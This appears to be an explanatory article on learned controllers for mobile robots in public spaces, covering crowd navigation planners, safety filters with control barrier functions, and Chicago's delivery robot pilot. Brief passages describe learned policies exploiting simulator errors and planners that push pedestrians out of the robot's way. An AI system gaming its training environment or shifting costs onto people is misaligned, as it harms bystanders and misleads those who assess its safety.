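# Learning algorithms in mobile robots and robot swarms in public spaces

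## How a learned controller moves a robot among people

A mobile robot moves itself through a space instead of working bolted to one spot. For a long time, most robots worked in factories, around people who were familiar with them. Mobile robots now also carry meals along sidewalks, drive passengers through cities without a human driver, and walk on two legs at public events. Many depend on a learned controller, which is software trained on data or by trial and error whose output helps determine how the robot moves. Delivery is the most common job in the research literature. *Human Interactions with Autonomous Mobile Robots in Public Spaces* (Karakaya, Camara and Perinpanayagam, 2025) reviewed 46 studies of small robots in public places and found that delivery robots made up 52% of the deployments.

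A learned controller sends its output to motors, whereas most software that learns from data produces a text, a picture or a score for a person to use. Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, observe that this adds a physical risk to a problem regulators had not solved, namely that nobody can easily explain why a trained model produced a given output.

### From sensor to motor

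A robot moving among people repeats a short cycle, often ten or more times a second. Engineers divide the cycle into perception, prediction, planning and low-level control. For example, a delivery robot might run this cycle as it travels along a sidewalk at 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace, and a pedestrian comes out of a doorway ahead.

The robot's cameras produce pixels, and its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, produces points. Perception software turns these into a list of objects and people with their positions and speeds: a wall, a lamp post, a person 4 m ahead and 3 m to the left who is walking towards the robot's path at 1.2 m/s.

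Commercial robots differ in whether they detect people and whether they distinguish between kinds of people. For *From complexity to commercial readiness*, Moe and Greenberg (2025) interviewed 16 roboticists with industry experience, who had worked on a total of twelve commercial robots. Five of the robots had no person detection, including a humanoid and two four-legged robots. Another five put all people into a single class. Only two could tell kinds of people apart, as a driverless car must to treat a police officer in the road differently from a construction worker. The sample is small, and Moe and Greenberg do not present it as representative. Some of the engineers defended the simple approach, arguing that a robot that stops for every obstacle doesn't need to distinguish people from boxes. That seems right for a slow robot that only stops and waits, but a robot that predicts how obstacles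 will move needs the distinction, because people, unlike boxes, move on their own.

Prediction estimates where each moving thing will be over the next few seconds. The crudest method extends its current motion in a straight line. By that estimate, the pedestrian reaches the robot's path in 2.5 seconds and the robot reaches the same point in about 2.7, so they would collide or nearly collide. The estimate will be wrong if the pedestrian stops to look at a phone, and as Strawn and Sokol point out, a robot often has no information about what others intend and no way to communicate with them.

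The planner compares possible paths against that forecast. If the robot slows to 1 m/s, it arrives after four seconds, when the pedestrian should be 1.8 m past the crossing point. Several of the studies that Karakaya and colleagues reviewed recommend that a robot stay farther from a person than from an object of the same size, because even a near miss frightens people.

Low-level control turns the command "1 m/s, straight on" into electric current. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes several layers in this step. Controllers apply filters and rate limits, often in firmware that the manufacturer keeps closed, and below them motor drivers cap the current and add their own delay. As a result, the robot never moves exactly as the software commanded. A tenth of a second later, the cycle starts again with fresh readings, and the robot, still close to its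 old speed, has moved about 15 cm. This repetition makes crude prediction tolerable, because if the pedestrian does stop, the robot detects it within the next few cycles.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) divides the cycle at a similar point, between "tactical" functions, which cover perceiving the surroundings and choosing and carrying out manoeuvres, and "operational" functions, which are small real-time corrections to steering, braking and speed.

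### Which parts are learned

A controller can use learning in one stage or in all of them. In a modular design, each stage is a separate program, so a trained network might detect pedestrians while hand-written rules choose the path. In an end-to-end design, a single trained system maps sensor readings to a path, or directly to steering and speed. A policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into its next action, and in an end-to-end design it is more or less the whole controller.

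The term "end-to-end" is now used more loosely. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a current driving system counts as end-to-end when training tunes the whole system towards the final driving plan, whether or not it still has recognisable parts. UniAD, one of the systems they discuss, still detects, maps and predicts, but its training ties those tasks to planning. The older meaning, a system that takes in a camera image and outputs a steering angle, describes only the simplest end-to-end systems.

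The choice between separate modules and a single *end-to-end* network matters most after something has gone wrong. Suppose a delivery robot clips a pedestrian's heel. With separate modules, an engineer can replay the recording and check whether the pedestrian was on the list of detected people, whether the forecast of their movement was sensible, and whether the planner left enough room. With a single network, there may be no list to check. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) counts having fewer components as an advantage of end-to-end designs but treats their lack of interpretability as a serious weakness. Guan and colleagues think the strong version of this objection is that engineers struggle to locate a failure once training has adjusted everything jointly. Readable intermediate outputs help with that, though a correct list of pedestrians does not guarantee that the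 robot will move around them safely.

A robot built from separate modules can fail even when each module passes its own test. For example, a detector can score well on a set of labelled photographs and still miss the one person who matters for the robot's next turn, because the score counts everyone equally.

Engineers can test the complete driving software in an open or closed loop. In an open-loop test, the software receives recorded sensor data, and engineers measure how far its proposed path is from the one the human driver took. The software's proposals don't change the recording. In a closed-loop test, the proposal moves the vehicle, in simulation or on a road, and the software has to deal with the consequences. Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they are weak evidence of how well the software drives. Guan and colleagues cite work showing that a model can do well on them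 by relying on the vehicle's own motion data and making little use of the camera images. A safe path can also lose points because it differs from the human's. Closed-loop simulation tests driving more directly, but its results depend on how well the simulator imitates traffic.

For these reasons, many designs add a separate safety filter that changes or overrides the policy's commands when they would break a safety condition. One robot in Moe and Greenberg's interviews had a bottom layer that stopped the vehicle if anyone came too close, whatever the layers above had planned. Some filters use mathematical proofs about which states are safe, while others use simple thresholds such as a minimum time to collision. A filter has to be strict enough to catch unsafe commands without leaving the robot stuck in every crowd. Guan and colleagues add that a filter can hide a poor planner, so they want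 developers to publish how often the filter intervenes. That seems a modest and useful request, since it would help distinguish a robot whose planner rarely needs the filter from one that avoids collisions only because the filter intervenes every few minutes.

### Learning by copying

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy the recorded actions of a person or another controller. For example, a worker might steer the delivery robot with a joystick for ten hours while the robot records camera images and the joystick position for each one. Training then adjusts the network until its output for a given image is close to the worker's joystick position, without anyone having to write rules for obstacles such as lamp posts.

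At a street corner, the worker sometimes turned left and sometimes right, although the images looked the same. A network that averages the two turns will head for the middle. Developers solve this by adding the route as an input, so that the policy learns what to do at the corner when the instruction is "left".

Drift is harder to fix. The worker kept to the centre of the sidewalk, so nearly every recorded image shows the view from there. If a small error by the policy puts the robot 20 cm nearer the kerb, the view is a little unfamiliar and the next error is likely to be larger. These errors compound until the camera images resemble nothing in the recordings, so a policy that matched the worker almost perfectly on recorded data can still steer the robot into the road. Open-loop scores are misleading mainly because they don't measure this compounding; in the recording, the robot is always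 back in the centre for the next image.

The usual remedy is to include examples of recovery in the training data. ChauffeurNet, a driving system that Guan and colleagues discuss, trained on recorded drives with artificial disturbances added, so that it also learned from off-centre positions. Another method trains a "teacher" policy in simulation with access to the exact position of everything, then trains a camera-only "student" to copy it. This works well except when the teacher reacts to something the student cannot see. If the teacher brakes for a child hidden behind a parked van, the student is trained to brake too, but its image shows only the van, so it cannot learn from the image why it should brake.

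### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. At each step t the policy receives a reward r_t, and training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the average over many runs, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a penalty that arrives in ten seconds has 37% of its full weight now.

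The developer chooses the rewards, which determine how the robot trades time against risk. Suppose it earns 10 points for crossing a busy plaza, loses 1 point per second of waiting, and loses 100 for touching anybody. A gap opens in the crowd, and driving through it carries a 2% chance of contact. Ignoring the discount factor γ, going now is worth 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 8 points on average, while waiting four seconds for a clear path is worth 10 − 4 = 6. Training will therefore favour the gap, and one such crossing in fifty will end in contact, even though the developer never explicitly programmed the robot to accept that risk. If the penalty for contact were 1,000 points, the same gap would be worth −10 and the robot would learn to wait.

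Developers have used reinforcement learning less than imitation learning for driving. Guan and colleagues think it helps most as a supplement to imitation, because a policy that acts during training can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

### From simulation to the street

Learning by trial and error involves thousands of mistakes, and no city will accept those on its sidewalks. Developers therefore train the policy in simulation and then run it on a physical robot, a step known as sim-to-real transfer. Current simulators can run thousands of virtual robots at once. This approach has produced four-legged robots that cope with rough ground, as well as racing drones that beat human champions.

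Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The performance gap is the difference in how well the same policy does in each, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. No simulator eliminates the reality gap, but a developer needs a small performance gap. A policy that tolerates the differences between simulation and reality can achieve this even if the simulator is crude.

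Many simulators assume that motors respond instantly. If the real brakes take an extra tenth of a second, a robot moving at 2.2 m/s rolls 22 cm further than it did in training, which may be the whole margin the policy learned to leave. The standard remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies the delay from run to run, along with the robot's mass, the friction of the ground and the noise in the sensors. A policy that has to succeed at every delay between, say, 0 and 0.2 seconds learns to brake earlier. Without this variation, training may reward braking later, because a policy can score highly by exploiting the simulator's errors.

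Simulators usually represent people as simplified agents with set patterns of motion and basic reactions to the robot, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may come to rely on those reactions. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a policy that never yields will look excellent. Racing drones and walking robots succeeded on problems where the main difficulty was physics, for which good equations exist. Those successes are poor evidence that a policy trained in simulation will behave well on a crowded pavement, where the main difficulty is the crowd.

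All of these methods train a policy to respond to situations like those in the data. In other situations its output can be almost anything, and even then it arrives on time and in the right format, with nothing to mark it as a guess. Developers try to attach a measure of uncertainty, but Guan and colleagues note that such measures can also become unreliable when conditions differ from the training data. Unusual cases can be part of everyday life. One engineer told Moe and Greenberg about people on scooters and skateboards, who "move in un-person-like ways". Each such case is rare, and there are too many kinds to list in advance.

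### Fleets and swarms

A fault in one robot's policy usually affects others too, because companies run fleets of robots that share the same software, operator and central services. Suppose a fleet has 500 robots and each breaks down independently, on average once in 1,000 days. The operator then deals with about one breakdown every two days and will practically never have fifty at once. But a faulty update or a lost data connection can stop all 500 within minutes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and reliability figures for single robots don't measure it.

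A swarm is many robots whose group behaviour arises from local sensing and local rules, without a central controller. Each robot responds to its neighbours, roughly as a bird does in a flock, and these responses make the group spread out or move together. A drone light show in which a central computer sets every flight path beforehand is not a swarm in this sense. A swarm does not depend on a central service, and it can usually keep working after losing a few robots. However, a bad rule can disrupt the whole group, because typically every robot follows the same one.

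### Limits, stops and help from a distance

Nobody can train or test a robot for every situation, so operators restrict where it runs by itself. A robot's operating domain, which regulators call the operational design domain, is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to run by itself. This domain can be very narrow. For example, the European Commission's rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, cover parking areas and speeds of up to 30 km/h.

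When an automated vehicle cannot continue safely, it is supposed to enter a minimal risk condition. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* (2026), which contains the state's autonomous-vehicle rules, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. The United Nations' draft guidance on automated driving uses the phrase "mitigated risk conditions", according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). That wording is arguably more accurate, because a car that stops in a live traffic lane or in front of a fire station reduces one risk but creates another. The European parking rules also guard against needless stops. If a brief positioning error makes a car appear to have left its operating domain, the car may continue once it has confirmed its location.

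A stopped robot often needs a person to get it moving again. Sometimes a passer-by helps, and Karakaya and colleagues describe a study of Starship delivery robots in which most people were willing to clear obstacles or push a stuck robot free. Companies also use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere guides a robot that cannot resolve a situation by itself. The remote assistant gives information, advice or a revised goal, or alerts the vehicle that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. California's rules distinguish this role from that of a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time. Before a company may run vehicles without a driver on board, it must tell the California DMV how quickly its assistants respond and state the average and maximum delay on the connection. Training for remote assistants is only now becoming standardised. SAE International's *AVSC Best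 Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* dates from August 2026.

Many robots gradually stop if they lose their connection for long enough. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators almost never include this behavior, so a policy may not have to handle such an emergency stop until the robot is on the street.

### Who acts first

An algorithm can have three kinds of relationship with the people responsible for it. In one, it recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it, as when a driver ignores a turn suggested by a navigation app. A bad recommendation then does harm only if someone follows it.

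A learned controller may act while a person can stop it. A test driver behind the wheel of an automated car has this job, as does an attendant who walks beside a delivery robot, ready to press a stop button. This protection depends on the person paying attention and having enough time to react.

A learned controller may require a person to take over, or it may act on its own, in which case people learn of it afterwards from a log, a complaint or a crash report. The engineering body SAE bases its levels of driving automation largely on this difference. According to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a Level 3 system can require the driver to take back control, for instance after a malfunction, while a Level 4 system never does.

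Which of these relations is possible depends on speed. Two seconds is a reasonable guess for how long a remote person needs to receive the video, notice the problem, press something and get the command back to the robot. At 5 mph, or 2.2 m/s, the robot travels 4.5 m in that time. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers another 2.8 m, so the gap shrinks by more than 7 m before the brakes engage. With an onboard check that reacts in 0.2 seconds, the robot travels less than half a metre before braking. At 25 mph, an ordinary city speed for a car, a vehicle travels 22 m in two seconds, or about five car lengths.

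A remote person cannot stop a robot in time, even one that moves at a jogger's pace. The robot has to stop itself, and people find out afterwards, even if it stopped too late or for no reason. The same remote person can be useful a minute later, when the robot is standing in front of a blocked sidewalk and someone has to decide whether it should go around by the road. The person has time to say no because the robot is not moving.

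## A single robot crossing a crowd

A robot that stops whenever its path looks unsafe does well on a quiet sidewalk, where the path soon clears, but in a dense crowd the path may never clear. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this as the freezing robot problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner rates every way forward as unsafe and the robot stands still. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) adds that the robot may instead make large detours to avoid people, which can also be dangerous. People cross the same crowds without much trouble, so a usable path normally exists and the planner fails to find it.

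### Why better forecasts are not enough

The problem seems to be uncertainty about where people will go. Anyone may turn or stop, so the area where each person might be grows with every step of the forecast. After a few seconds, the areas for a dozen people can cover the whole room. The robot therefore seems to need more precise forecasts.

Trautman tested this idea mathematically by supposing that the forecasts are perfect. The planner knows exactly where each of n people will walk, and the cost of a robot path f is

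J(f) = c(f, z₁, …, zₙ),

where zᵢ is the path of person i and c adds the length of the robot's path to penalties for hitting anyone. The room stays the same size while each extra person's path fills more of it, so the cost of the best remaining path rises, and with enough people there is no free path left. Uncertain forecasts make even more of the room look occupied. The crowd doesn't have to be large, either. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder will block a corridor if the planner assumes that they will hold their line.

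In practice, people in a crowd usually part to let someone through. The calculation goes wrong because it fixes their paths zᵢ in advance, whereas people adjust their paths to each other as they walk. A planner therefore needs interaction-aware prediction, which forecasts how people will respond to the robot's movement. *SICNav* (Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2023) cites supporting evidence that a more accurate prediction model did not make a robot navigate better when prediction and planning stayed separate.

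*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also treats a model of joint avoidance as necessary in dense crowds. *Frozone* (2020) tries to do without one. Its method identifies pedestrians likely to cause a freeze and steers the robot away from the area they are about to fill. The method is meant for crowds of up to about one person per square metre, and *Frozone* acknowledges that beyond a certain density it is hard to avoid freezing completely unless people cooperate. The papers thus disagree mostly about how dense a crowd must be before the robot needs people's help.

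### Treating the robot as one more pedestrian

Trautman rejects planners that assume everyone will give way to the robot, because this assumption makes the robot "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. Such a planner would find a path through any crowd by driving at people.

The alternative is to treat the robot as one more pedestrian and assign a probability to whole sets of paths, the robot's included. Trautman's model starts from the separate forecasts and multiplies them by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

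ψ = 1 − α·exp(−d²/2s²).

Here d is the distance between the two walkers, s controls the width of the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, controls its strength. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two walkers occupy the same spot, 0.40 when they are s apart and 0.99 at three times that distance. Sets of paths that contain a near-collision become very improbable, but the formula does not specify which of the two has to swerve. The planner finds the most probable set, the robot takes the first step of its own path in that set, and the planner repeats the calculation. If somebody keeps walking straight at the robot, the new observations gradually outweigh the expectation that they will yield, and the robot goes around them.

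Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the model at lunchtime in a Caltech cafeteria. A wheeled robot had to cross 6 m between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, among real customers. Over about three months the team attempted around 800 runs and completed 488, at densities approaching one person per square metre. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, but the planner received only the five most relevant tracks, roughly what sensors on the robot might have supplied. The team used recorded tracks to learn how customers walked and where they tended to go, but the rule for keeping apart was the hand-written formula above.

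To prevent collisions, an operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, and the run was counted as unsafe. A planner with no model of cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, against 19% of 108 runs for the full cooperative planner. A simpler cooperative planner, without the information about customers' destinations, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. The uncooperative planner did have that information, so most of the improvement probably came from modelling how people respond to the robot, not from better forecasts of individuals.

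The uncooperative planner tended to avoid people by moving the robot along the walls, which was unsafe because the robot could not steer precisely enough. A reactive planner, which headed straight for the goal and slowed down for anyone in the way, was always safe but could not make progress above 0.55 people per square metre. Human operators with a remote control did better than the automated planners at all densities, but they found the task extremely hard above 0.8 people per square metre.

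An operator walked within a few metres of the robot on every run, and signs at the doors told customers about the robot. Both probably changed how customers behaved. The comparison between planners should still hold, because the team kept the conditions as similar as it could, but the percentages might be quite different for an unattended robot.

Cooperation also depends on people noticing the robot. The team's first version, with a camera about 0.9 m above the ground and a laptop on top, was nearly invisible to customers once density passed 0.3 people per square metre. The team then gave it a body as bulky as a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

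### A policy that learned to keep right

A robot at MIT learned how to pass people by reinforcement learning. In *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct* (Chu, 2017), Michael Everett, one of the robot's developers, objects that planning around everyone's likely path "takes forever to compute", so the robot still hasn't moved when the person has already walked past. The MIT team moved the slow computation into training. In simulation, the policy learned which paths to take given the positions and speeds of others, with a penalty for passing on the wrong side. On the real robot, the policy only had to pick a velocity every tenth of a second.

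A policy of this kind contains no explicit forecast of how people will respond, only what it picked up from the simulated pedestrians.

The knee-high robot drove through the corridors of MIT's Stata Center at 1.2 m/s, a normal walking speed, for 20 minutes at a time without any collisions. The trial is good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can work in a busy building. Chu does not give the number of runs, the density of people or how often anyone intervened, so it is hard to tell from the trial how often the policy would fail. Everett described crowds as future work, because a group of five people walking together may call for a different rule than five individuals.

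### Jack in Munich

By 2025, researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the University of Toronto could do the joint computation in about a tenth of a second on a laptop that the robot carried. Their robot, Jack, has four wheels, weighs 20 kg and stands about half a metre tall.

Jack's planner, SICNav, contains a small prediction problem for each person. It assumes that people follow a rule called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, which engineers first devised for controlling swarms. Under ORCA, a person has a preferred velocity v_pref, pointing to where they want to go, and chooses the velocity v that minimises

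|v − v_pref|²

while staying below a top speed and avoiding velocities that would lead to a collision within the next couple of seconds. The robot's plan affects which velocities those are. If the robot plans to pass on the left, the predicted person shifts to the right.

The robot's own optimization problem is to get close to its goal with little effort while staying within limits on speed and acceleration and keeping a minimum distance from everybody. Samavi and colleagues replace each person's optimization problem with the equations that hold at its solution, leaving a single problem that a standard solver can handle. The robot plans two seconds ahead and replans ten times a second.

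heise online's *TUM*, a news report on the project, describes Jack as learning by adopting the way people move. That is misleading for this version of the planner. Jack uses a trained network to detect people in its lidar images, but ORCA is a fixed rule, and the 2023 paper uses recordings of real pedestrians to check ORCA's forecasts. The team has also developed a variant that predicts people's intentions with a trained model.

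It is debatable whether people behave enough like ORCA. The cafeteria team tried a related rule to steer its robot but abandoned it, partly because noisy tracking made the robot erratic and partly because people don't choose velocities in the way the rule assumes. Samavi and colleagues use ORCA to forecast people's movements and defend it on accuracy. They checked its forecasts against recordings, and they cite work in which ORCA was about as accurate as leading trained models. For a planner that replans ten times a second, accurate short forecasts probably matter more than whether people really follow the rule.

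Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, report preliminary results from the Munich campus. Jack drove 6.73 km in 1 hour and 51 minutes, at an average of about 1 m/s, and a person took over 49 times. That is about one takeover every 137 m, but the rate varied a lot by place:

| Area | Distance | Takeovers | Distance per takeover | People in view, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
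| Indoors | 0.96 km | 2 | 480 m | 2.5 |
| Main campus | 3.75 km | 20 | 188 m | 3.1 |
| Sidewalks | 2.02 km | 27 | 75 m | 2.7 |

The sidewalks had the most takeovers, though not the most people. Samavi and colleagues attribute this to the kerb, because Jack could not detect a step down and sometimes tried to drive off the sidewalk. The trial is therefore better evidence about the whole robot than about how it handles people. There were also only two or three people in view, a much lower density than those at which planners froze in the cafeteria. The planner models responses only for the two people who would collide with the robot soonest and treats everyone else as a static obstacle, so in a packed crowd it would again treat most people as obstacles that never make room.

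The operating statistics list takeovers and no collisions, and the team had yet to compare SICNav with other planners on the same routes.

### Blending a learned policy with an optimising controller

Two designs from 2026 divide the work between a learned policy and an optimising controller. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning picks a point for the robot to follow, so that it joins a group of people already moving in a useful direction. The controller then plans the next short stretch of path and keeps the robot clear of anyone nearby. Because the robot uses a gap that people have already made for themselves, it needs less cooperation from them.

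Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement and Model Predictive Control Switching for Safe Human-Robot Cooperative Navigation*, present ARMS, a system for a robot that follows one person through clutter, for instance while carrying a load. It runs two controllers side by side. One is a policy trained by reinforcement learning to stay about 1.1 m from its guide without hitting anything. The other is an optimisation that looks one step ahead and enforces a minimum clearance. A small trained network, the switcher, mixes their commands:

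command = (1 − m)·(learned command) + m·(optimised command),

with m between 0 and 1. Training encourages the switcher to favour the optimiser in open space and the learned policy in tight spots. If the learned command would break the clearance limit and the optimiser has a solution, m jumps to 1 and the optimiser takes over. If the optimiser has no solution, the learned policy drives.

Liu and colleagues measured success in simulation and averaged each figure over 300 trials. A trial failed if the robot hit something, came within 0.5 m of its guide or lost contact with the guide.

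| Controller | Clear corridor | Obstacles along the sides | Obstacles on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at a point ahead | 95.3% | 44.6% | 18.7% |
| Optimiser looking ten steps ahead | 98.4% | 53.1% | 24.1% |
| Hand-written avoidance rule | 96.2% | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Learned policy alone | 98.9% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| ARMS | 99.1% | 93.7% | 82.5% |

The ten-step optimiser's 24.1% fits the argument for letting the learned policy take over. The optimiser simplifies the space around the robot, and in narrow gaps the simplified limits can rule out every movement even though a path exists. ARMS's advantage over the learned policy alone is much less certain. With 300 independent trials each, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, as large as the difference itself. Blending can also lower the success rate. When the team replaced the trained switcher with simpler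 rules, success on the hardest course fell to 72.1% and 78.3%, both below the learned policy alone.

None of these trials included a crowd. Each had one guide, who averaged about 0.3 m/s, and stationary obstacles. During training, the simulator gave the policy the guide's exact position. The team also ran ARMS on a real robot indoors without retraining. It followed its operator successfully, but they report only qualitative results. They disclaim any formal safety guarantee because the clearance limits apply only when the optimiser finds a solution.

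### A filter with a guarantee

A safety filter can come with a proof, provided that certain assumptions hold. Let d be the distance from the robot to a person, and define

h = d − 0.5 m.

The robot respects a half-metre margin as long as h is not negative. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −a·h,

where a is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Under this condition h can shrink, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. To see that it never gets below zero, multiply h by e^(at). The product changes at the rate e^(at)·(dh/dt + a·h), which the condition keeps from being negative. The product therefore never drops below its starting value h(0), and so

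h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−at).

A robot that starts outside the margin stays outside. Engineers call a function such as h a control barrier function if the robot always has a command that meets the condition.

The next step is to turn the condition into a speed limit. Let v be the robot's speed towards the person and w the person's speed towards the robot. The gap closes at v + w, so dh/dt = −(v + w), and the condition becomes

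v ≤ a·h − w.

The filter picks the command nearest to the learned policy's command among those that satisfy this limit. With a = 1 per second and a distance of 1.5 m, h is 1 m, so the robot may approach a standing person at up to 1 m/s. If the policy outputs 1.4 m/s towards the person and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the 1.4 to 1.0 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.2 m/s, the limit is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 m/s, and the robot must back away at 0.2 m/s or faster.

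The constant a determines how late the robot brakes. A robot that approaches a standing person exactly at the limit has to decelerate at a times its speed, so at 1 m/s it needs 1 m/s² of braking if a = 1 per second. The clearance limit in ARMS has the same form, with a = 20 per second, because it is computed only one step of 0.05 seconds ahead. At 1 m/s, it has no effect until the robot is 5 cm from the margin, and obeying it would then take 20 m/s² of braking, but the simulated robot could manage only 1 m/s². The optimiser is also bound by that acceleration limit, so it soon has no solution and the learned policy takes over. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to narrow passages, but this arithmetic suggests that speed alone could cause them.

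### What the guarantee assumes

The filter needs correct sensing. If the lidar reads 20 cm too far, the robot stops 30 cm from the person instead of 50. If the detector misses someone, the filter has no h for them and imposes no limit. If the filter treats an approaching person as a static obstacle, as Jack's planner does with everyone beyond the two it models, it would let the robot in the example above drive forwards at 1 m/s when it should reverse. The gap would close at 2.2 m/s, and the person would be inside the margin in less than half a second unless a new reading corrected the mistake.

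It also needs a bound on human motion. A standing person can start walking between two readings, so a strict guarantee has to replace w with the highest speed the person might reach. If that is 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, the robot may approach a standing person only from more than 2 m away and has to retreat from anyone closer. If the person might run at 4 m/s, the distance grows to 4.5 m. On a busy sidewalk this robot would mostly back away, which is the freezing robot problem again. A developer can avoid that by assuming a lower top speed, but then the proof does not cover people who move faster.

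In the thesis *Safe and Interaction-Aware Local Motion Planning in Human-Centered Environments*, Knödler (2025) says the main difficulties with control barrier functions are limits on the robot's motion and errors in its model. Knödler develops a version that stays safe under any disturbance up to a fixed size, but only an approximation of it ran on hardware.

The robot also needs enough room and speed to retreat. If the person in the example keeps coming at 1.2 m/s, the required retreat speed rises from 0.2 m/s towards 1.2 m/s. A robot that can reverse at only 0.5 m/s reaches its limit when the person is 1.2 m away, and the person crosses the margin a second later. A robot with a wall 1 m behind it runs out of space after about a second and a half. When two people approach from opposite sides, each person's limit requires a movement that the other's forbids, and no command along that line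 satisfies both. Such conflicts are common in crowds. If people stood at random at a density of one per square metre, more than half of the floor would be within 0.5 m of someone, so the robot would often be inside the margin before it moved.

Automated cars use override rules with a similar purpose, based on the gap to the vehicle ahead. A following car rarely has to reverse, which makes its problem simpler.

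### What collision counts miss

A robot can avoid driving into people by staying still, so a collision count needs at least a measure of progress beside it. Estimating a collision rate also requires a lot of driving. If a robot drove as far as Jack did, 6.73 km, without hitting anyone, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it collides less than about once every 2.2 km, a distance a delivery robot might cover in a single trip. Where a person can take over, the count also depends on how quickly they do so.

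Neither collisions nor travel times show who gave way. The cafeteria study measured efficiency by how long the robot took to reach its goal. SICNav's objective penalises the robot's effort and its distance from its goal, but not detours that people make. Suppose a robot saves four seconds by pushing through a group, and eight people each lose one second stepping aside. The robot does better by both measures, although the people lose twice as much time as it saves. Some pedestrians in Chicago have complained of having to make way for commercial delivery robots.

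Interaction-aware planning makes this more pressing because it relies on people moving. In simulations by Samavi and colleagues, the robot waited for others to pass but also got them to move out of its way. Knödler found that a planner which models pedestrians' reactions can guide where they walk, and warns that its cost function needs careful design to prevent exploitation. A robot can also ask people to move. *L2B* (2020) describes one that addresses nearby pedestrians to clear a path. Asking at least makes the robot's goal clear, but a person with a pram or a wheelchair may have nowhere to go. A planner that gives everyone the same avoidance rule will overestimate how easily such people can move.

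Discomfort is harder to measure than delay. ARMS counts any approach within 0.5 m of the guide as a failure, which is better than counting only contact, but a fixed distance does not account for how fast the robot approached or whether the person saw it. A robot that stops can also unsettle people. Trautman and colleagues observed that people struggle to tell whether a motionless robot is switched off or waiting for them. Their cooperative planner instead kept turning the robot on the spot while it searched for a way through. One customer worked out what the robot was doing and kept moving to stay in front of it, so that it kept turning and could not leave, which the team called the "robot dance".

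## Delivery robots on Chicago's sidewalks

The Caltech cafeteria robot always had an operator nearby. By May 2026, about 100 delivery robots were driving around Chicago without an escort, among people who had not agreed to share the sidewalks with them.

The Chicago City Council approved a pilot programme for sidewalk delivery robots in 2022. *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*, published by the City of Chicago, describes how a robot company partners with restaurants and carries their orders a short distance along sidewalks and across crosswalks. The company needs a permit from the city's business department, which runs the pilot with the transportation department. Supply Chain Dive reported at the time that researchers had judged sidewalk robots not ready for permanent programmes and in need of more pilots.

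Two California companies, Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, are taking part in the pilot, which ends in May 2027 unless the council acts. Coco got its licence in November 2024 and Serve launched in September 2025, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. The transportation department wants to know whether robots can "safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". This standard is demanding because a robot that stops on a narrow sidewalk nearly always inconveniences someone.

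### What the robots sense and who drives them

*Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026), written by Serve's head of safety, gives the fullest account of the company's robot. The robot carries lidar, cameras, GPS and inertial sensors, which measure the robot's acceleration and rotation. It uses trained models to interpret its surroundings, then sets its speed according to estimated risk, moving quickly in the open and slowly near blind corners or crowds. A rule-based safety filter keeps it within fixed limits.

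Streeter calls the system a combination of "end-to-end learning" and rules. Reuters' *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*, from December 2026, describes the navigation as hand-coded until then. Both accounts can be true if trained networks handled perception and hand-written logic chose the path. The system probably worked this way in March 2026, when a Serve robot hit a bus shelter.

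Serve's new model, announced in December, uses lidar and camera data to infer what people nearby intend and adjusts the robot's route accordingly. The company says the model cut human interventions by a third and raised the robots' speed in crowded places by more than 50%. Neither figure measures how often people had to step aside for the robots.

Serve's robots mostly drive themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026) reports that they have operated at what the industry calls Level 4 since 2022, with a remote pilot or a worker on the street helping when a robot gets stuck or someone attacks it. Such help is compatible with Level 4 as long as the robot can stop safely by itself before it arrives.

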